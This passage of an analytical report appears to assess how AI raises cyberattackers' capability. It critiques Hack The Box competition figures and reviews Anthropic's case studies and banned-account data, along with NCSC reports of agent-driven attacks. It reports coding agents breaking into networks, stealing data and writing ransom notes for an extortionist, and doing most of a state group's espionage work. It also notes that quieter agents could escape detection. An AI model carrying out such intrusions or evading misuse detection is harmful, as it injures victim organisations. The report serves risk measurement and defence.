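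The news coverage drew opposite lessons from the report. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) emphasised the experts' gains, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. Both readings have support in the company's figures:

| Teams compared | AI teams' advantage in solve rate | AI teams' advantage in speed |
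|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | Not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

Among the best teams, AI mostly saved time on challenges that good hackers could solve without it. The top human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the top AI team solved 32. Among lower-ranked teams, those with AI solved many more challenges than human-only teams of similar rank. However, SecurityBrief reports that the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower because they often got stuck in unproductive loops.

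Even the overall speed advantage is uncertain. Hack The Box says AI teams were 43% faster among all teams that solved a challenge, but Help Net Security says they were slightly slower on average. Hack The Box used median times, so the difference may come from a few very slow AI teams that raised the average without changing the median much.

The company calculated the 3.2 figure in an unusual way. It divided the AI teams' solve rate on each challenge by the human teams' rate, then averaged these ratios. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and human teams solve it 20% of the time, a ratio of 2. On a second challenge, the rates are 4% and 0.5%, a ratio of 8. The average ratio is 5, but the AI teams solve only about 2.1 times as many challenges in total. Challenges that hardly anyone solves can therefore raise the figure a lot.

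Using ratios can also change the difficulty level at which AI's advantage looks largest. AI teams solved 42.6% of very easy challenges and human teams 19.1%, while on easy challenges the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%. The ratio is higher for easy challenges, but the difference is larger for very easy ones, at 23.5 percentage points against 14.2. Hack The Box concludes that AI's advantage peaks at medium difficulty, where the average ratio is 3.89, compared with 2.97 on hard challenges. The advantage may not peak there if it is measured by the number of extra challenges solved.

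A more serious problem is that the company grouped teams by their rank in the same competition. Rank depends on a team's agent as well as its members' skill, so beginners with an excellent agent could count as elite. The speed gain among top teams may partly reflect how well their agents worked. The top group is also small. If the company ranked the two kinds of team separately, the top 5% of AI teams was only six teams.

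Teams also weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those that entered with an agent may have been keener, better funded or more skilled to begin with. Hack The Box has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it recommends that employers train staff to work with AI and sells such training. The competition is good evidence that AI teams could solve many professional challenges in late 2025, but it can't show how much AI helped people at any given skill level.

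### Solving a task without learning the skill

Hack The Box calls the gains of weaker teams a "productivity illusion" because beginners with AI can produce answers they lack the knowledge to check. Results from student competitions provide some support for this. According to CyLab Security Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* (2026), which draws on six years of data, students who returned to competition once AI tools were common improved about half as fast as earlier returning students. However, new entrants were better prepared than any earlier group.

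Other things may have changed over those years, so AI might not be the only cause. If the pattern is real, a person who solves an apprentice task with AI hasn't necessarily acquired an apprentice's skill, and might be helpless if the model became unavailable or made mistakes. This doesn't protect victims while the model works, but it affects how long the uplift lasts after a company bans an account.

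It also makes challenges harder to rate. The Institute's reviewers used competition results to judge the difficulty of some public tasks, and those results will measure human skill less and less as contestants bring agents. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that, in the company's main team competitions, two teams solved every challenge in 2024, three did in 2025 and 15 did in 2026. The number and mix of challenges changed from year to year, so these counts aren't a precise measure of progress, but a reviewer who relied on the 2026 results without allowing for AI use could easily rate a challenge too low.

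### Three cases from 2025

Trials measure what ordinary volunteers can do, but criminals are self-selected and choose their victims. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises several cases that Anthropic investigated in 2025. Three are especially relevant to the tiers.

In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used a coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month. The agent broke into networks, stole passwords and data, and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. In the second, people used AI to make up for their lack of expertise in cryptography, and sold ransomware to other criminals. In the third, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 ran an espionage campaign against targets that included government agencies and technology companies. AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

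The tiers in this table are estimates based on the Institute's definitions:

| Attacker | What the AI did | Tier of the work | Tier of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist | Much of the intrusion, data theft and ransom writing | Apprentice to practitioner | Technical non-expert by skill, apprentice by criminal role |
| Ransomware sellers | Supplied the missing expertise | Practitioner | Below practitioner by skill, practitioner by criminal role |
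| GTG-1002 | 80–90% of tactical operations | Practitioner, perhaps expert in places | Individual skill unknown; the group belongs at one of the nation-state levels the Institute dropped after 2024 |

The practitioner definition lists ransomware developers as an example, but the ransomware sellers show that someone can become one with AI, without a practitioner's experience or expertise. The example was presumably a good guide to skill when only skilled people could write ransomware, but it becomes less reliable as more unskilled people write it with AI.

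The extortionist is the best evidence that a model can raise a low-skilled person above their own tier. It is less clear how much of the work the AI did. Jackson and colleagues describe the agent as working autonomously, but in comparing the case with GTG-1002, they say that humans remained heavily involved in directing operations. Both could be true if the criminal chose the victims and approved each stage while the agent did the technical work. In that case, the AI would have given the criminal strong uplift but replaced a human only in the technical work.

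There is also no control group. Criminals could buy attack tools and stolen passwords long before chatbots existed, so a determined extortionist might have attacked some of the 17 organisations without AI, though they would probably have needed accomplices or much more time.

GTG-1002 is a different case because it is a state-sponsored group, which can already hire skilled hackers. AI seems to have given it speed and scale. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The operators built a system that let the model link the stages of an attack and act on what it found, with people stepping in at a few key moments.

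The 80–90% figure is a share of operations and doesn't account for their difficulty, so the remaining 10–20% could include the decisions that took the most judgement. Building the system around the model and selecting the targets also took skill. The model did much of the work that people would otherwise have done to carry out the intrusions, but it didn't replace the state behind them.

### How a low-skilled attacker succeeded where volunteers failed

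Differences in tools and time may explain why the extortionist succeeded when nearly everyone with AI in RAND's trial failed the harder attack chains. The extortionist had an agent and a month, while the volunteers had chatbots and eight hours.

RAND also gave everyone fixed targets, which is probably just as important. A criminal can try many organisations and exploit whichever ones they manage to break into. An attacker who succeeds against only 1% of organisations will still break into about 20 if they try 2,000. Success rates on a fixed set of tasks understate what such an attacker can achieve, because each failure sets them back little and they can switch to an easier victim.

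Trials also measure how typical participants perform, while news reports cover exceptional attackers. Suppose one novice in a thousand has the patience and luck to carry out a serious attack with AI. A trial with 40 novices would have a 4% chance of including at least one such person, but if a million novices tried, a thousand would succeed. The average uplift in a trial can therefore be near zero even if AI is increasing crime.

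### The accounts that Anthropic banned

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up scores for the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

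An attacker's technical skill was a weak guide to risk. After the researchers removed skill from the risk score, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the most skilled attackers used only slightly more techniques than the least skilled, averaging about 20 compared with about 16. GTG-1002, which received the maximum risk score of 100, used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more.

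If low-skilled people with AI do behave much like skilled ones, a person's skill tier is no longer a good guide to the danger they pose. Guru and colleagues argue that the most dangerous attackers differ from others in the system they build around the model. Building that system also takes skill, but the tiers don't directly measure it.

However, the correlation may understate the importance of skill. Anthropic had to judge skill from what people did on its service, where the model's work can make a beginner look competent. A skilled attacker may also ask less of the model, which would lower the part of the score that measures the model's contribution. And the score measures how worrying an account is, not whether an attack worked, so someone who wrote working malware but never used it could still score fairly high.

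Most accounts used AI to prepare attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used it to write malware, while only 54 used it to move through a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. In the second half of the year, more people of low and middling skill used models in live operations. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but one would also expect a rise if agents were starting to take over the harder stages for people who couldn't do them alone.

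About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, but attackers who used only the chat interface had about the same risk scores as those who used coding agents. This suggests that people without agents also had malicious intent and made serious requests. It doesn't contradict RAND's results, because RAND measured whether attacks succeeded, which Anthropic's score doesn't cover.

### The rise in attacks in late 2026

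By autumn 2026, the evidence no longer came mainly from AI companies. In November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* advised organisations on defending against attacks by AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had suffered such attacks since September. The attackers ran software made for authorised security testing, using cheap open models or model access bought from illicit resellers.

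The agency stressed that none of the weaknesses were new. The agents' tools gave attackers only what a typical threat actor could already get, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But it described an "uplift in capability", because the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures and cost little to run.

These statements are consistent if the uplift was in the amount of work done. A patient technical non-expert or apprentice could always look for passwords left in public view, but an agent can do it across thousands of organisations. The tiers grade difficulty, so they don't measure this kind of gain, and neither does the definition of uplift in the 2024 safety case template.

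Martin also says that one of these tools, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October, and that the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. An opportunist and a state agency may therefore run the same software against the same weakness. Their technical work would be in the same tier, but the agency could do far more with what it stole.

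By then, the strongest models could solve most of the Institute's expert tasks and entire simulated networks. The attacks the NCSC described needed much less skill. Attackers may have lacked access to the best models or been slow to learn to use them, or they may have had no reason to use difficult methods while easy ones still worked. Whatever the reason, a high score in the expert tier was a poor guide to which attacks would increase first.

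Although these attacks showed limited skill, the NCSC warned in December that the progress of frontier models changes the risk for all organisations (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*).

### Attacks that nobody detects

All these cases come from attackers whom somebody noticed, and careless attackers are easier to notice. Suppose equal numbers of skilled and unskilled people misuse a model, and the company catches half of the unskilled but only a tenth of the skilled. About 83% of the accounts it bans will belong to unskilled people, and a reader of its reports would wrongly conclude that AI mainly attracts beginners.

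The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) points out that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately use open models or other providers. As open models improve, low-skilled attackers can switch to them too, so banned accounts will become a less complete record of both groups.

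The NCSC's evidence has the same bias for a different reason. The NCSC noted that attacks by agents are currently noisy and so easy to detect, but that future tools might be quieter. Its count would miss any agents that already work quietly. Investigators may also fail to recognise AI in a successful attack, since a competent agent can leave much the same traces as a competent person.

Companies then choose which cases to publish, and they prefer striking ones. They rarely report on an unskilled person who spends a week with an agent and achieves nothing. The published cases are good evidence that a low-skilled person can carry out work above their tier, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody has counted the novices who failed.

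The bias has less effect on the finding that an attacker's own skill can differ from the skill their attack shows. One well-documented extortionist is enough to show this, if investigators judged the person's ability correctly. Investigators could check that better by recording what the operator could do before using AI, which decisions the operator made during the attack, and where the agent needed help. Reports with those details from many attacks would let the Institute compare each operator's tier with the tier of the work they got done.
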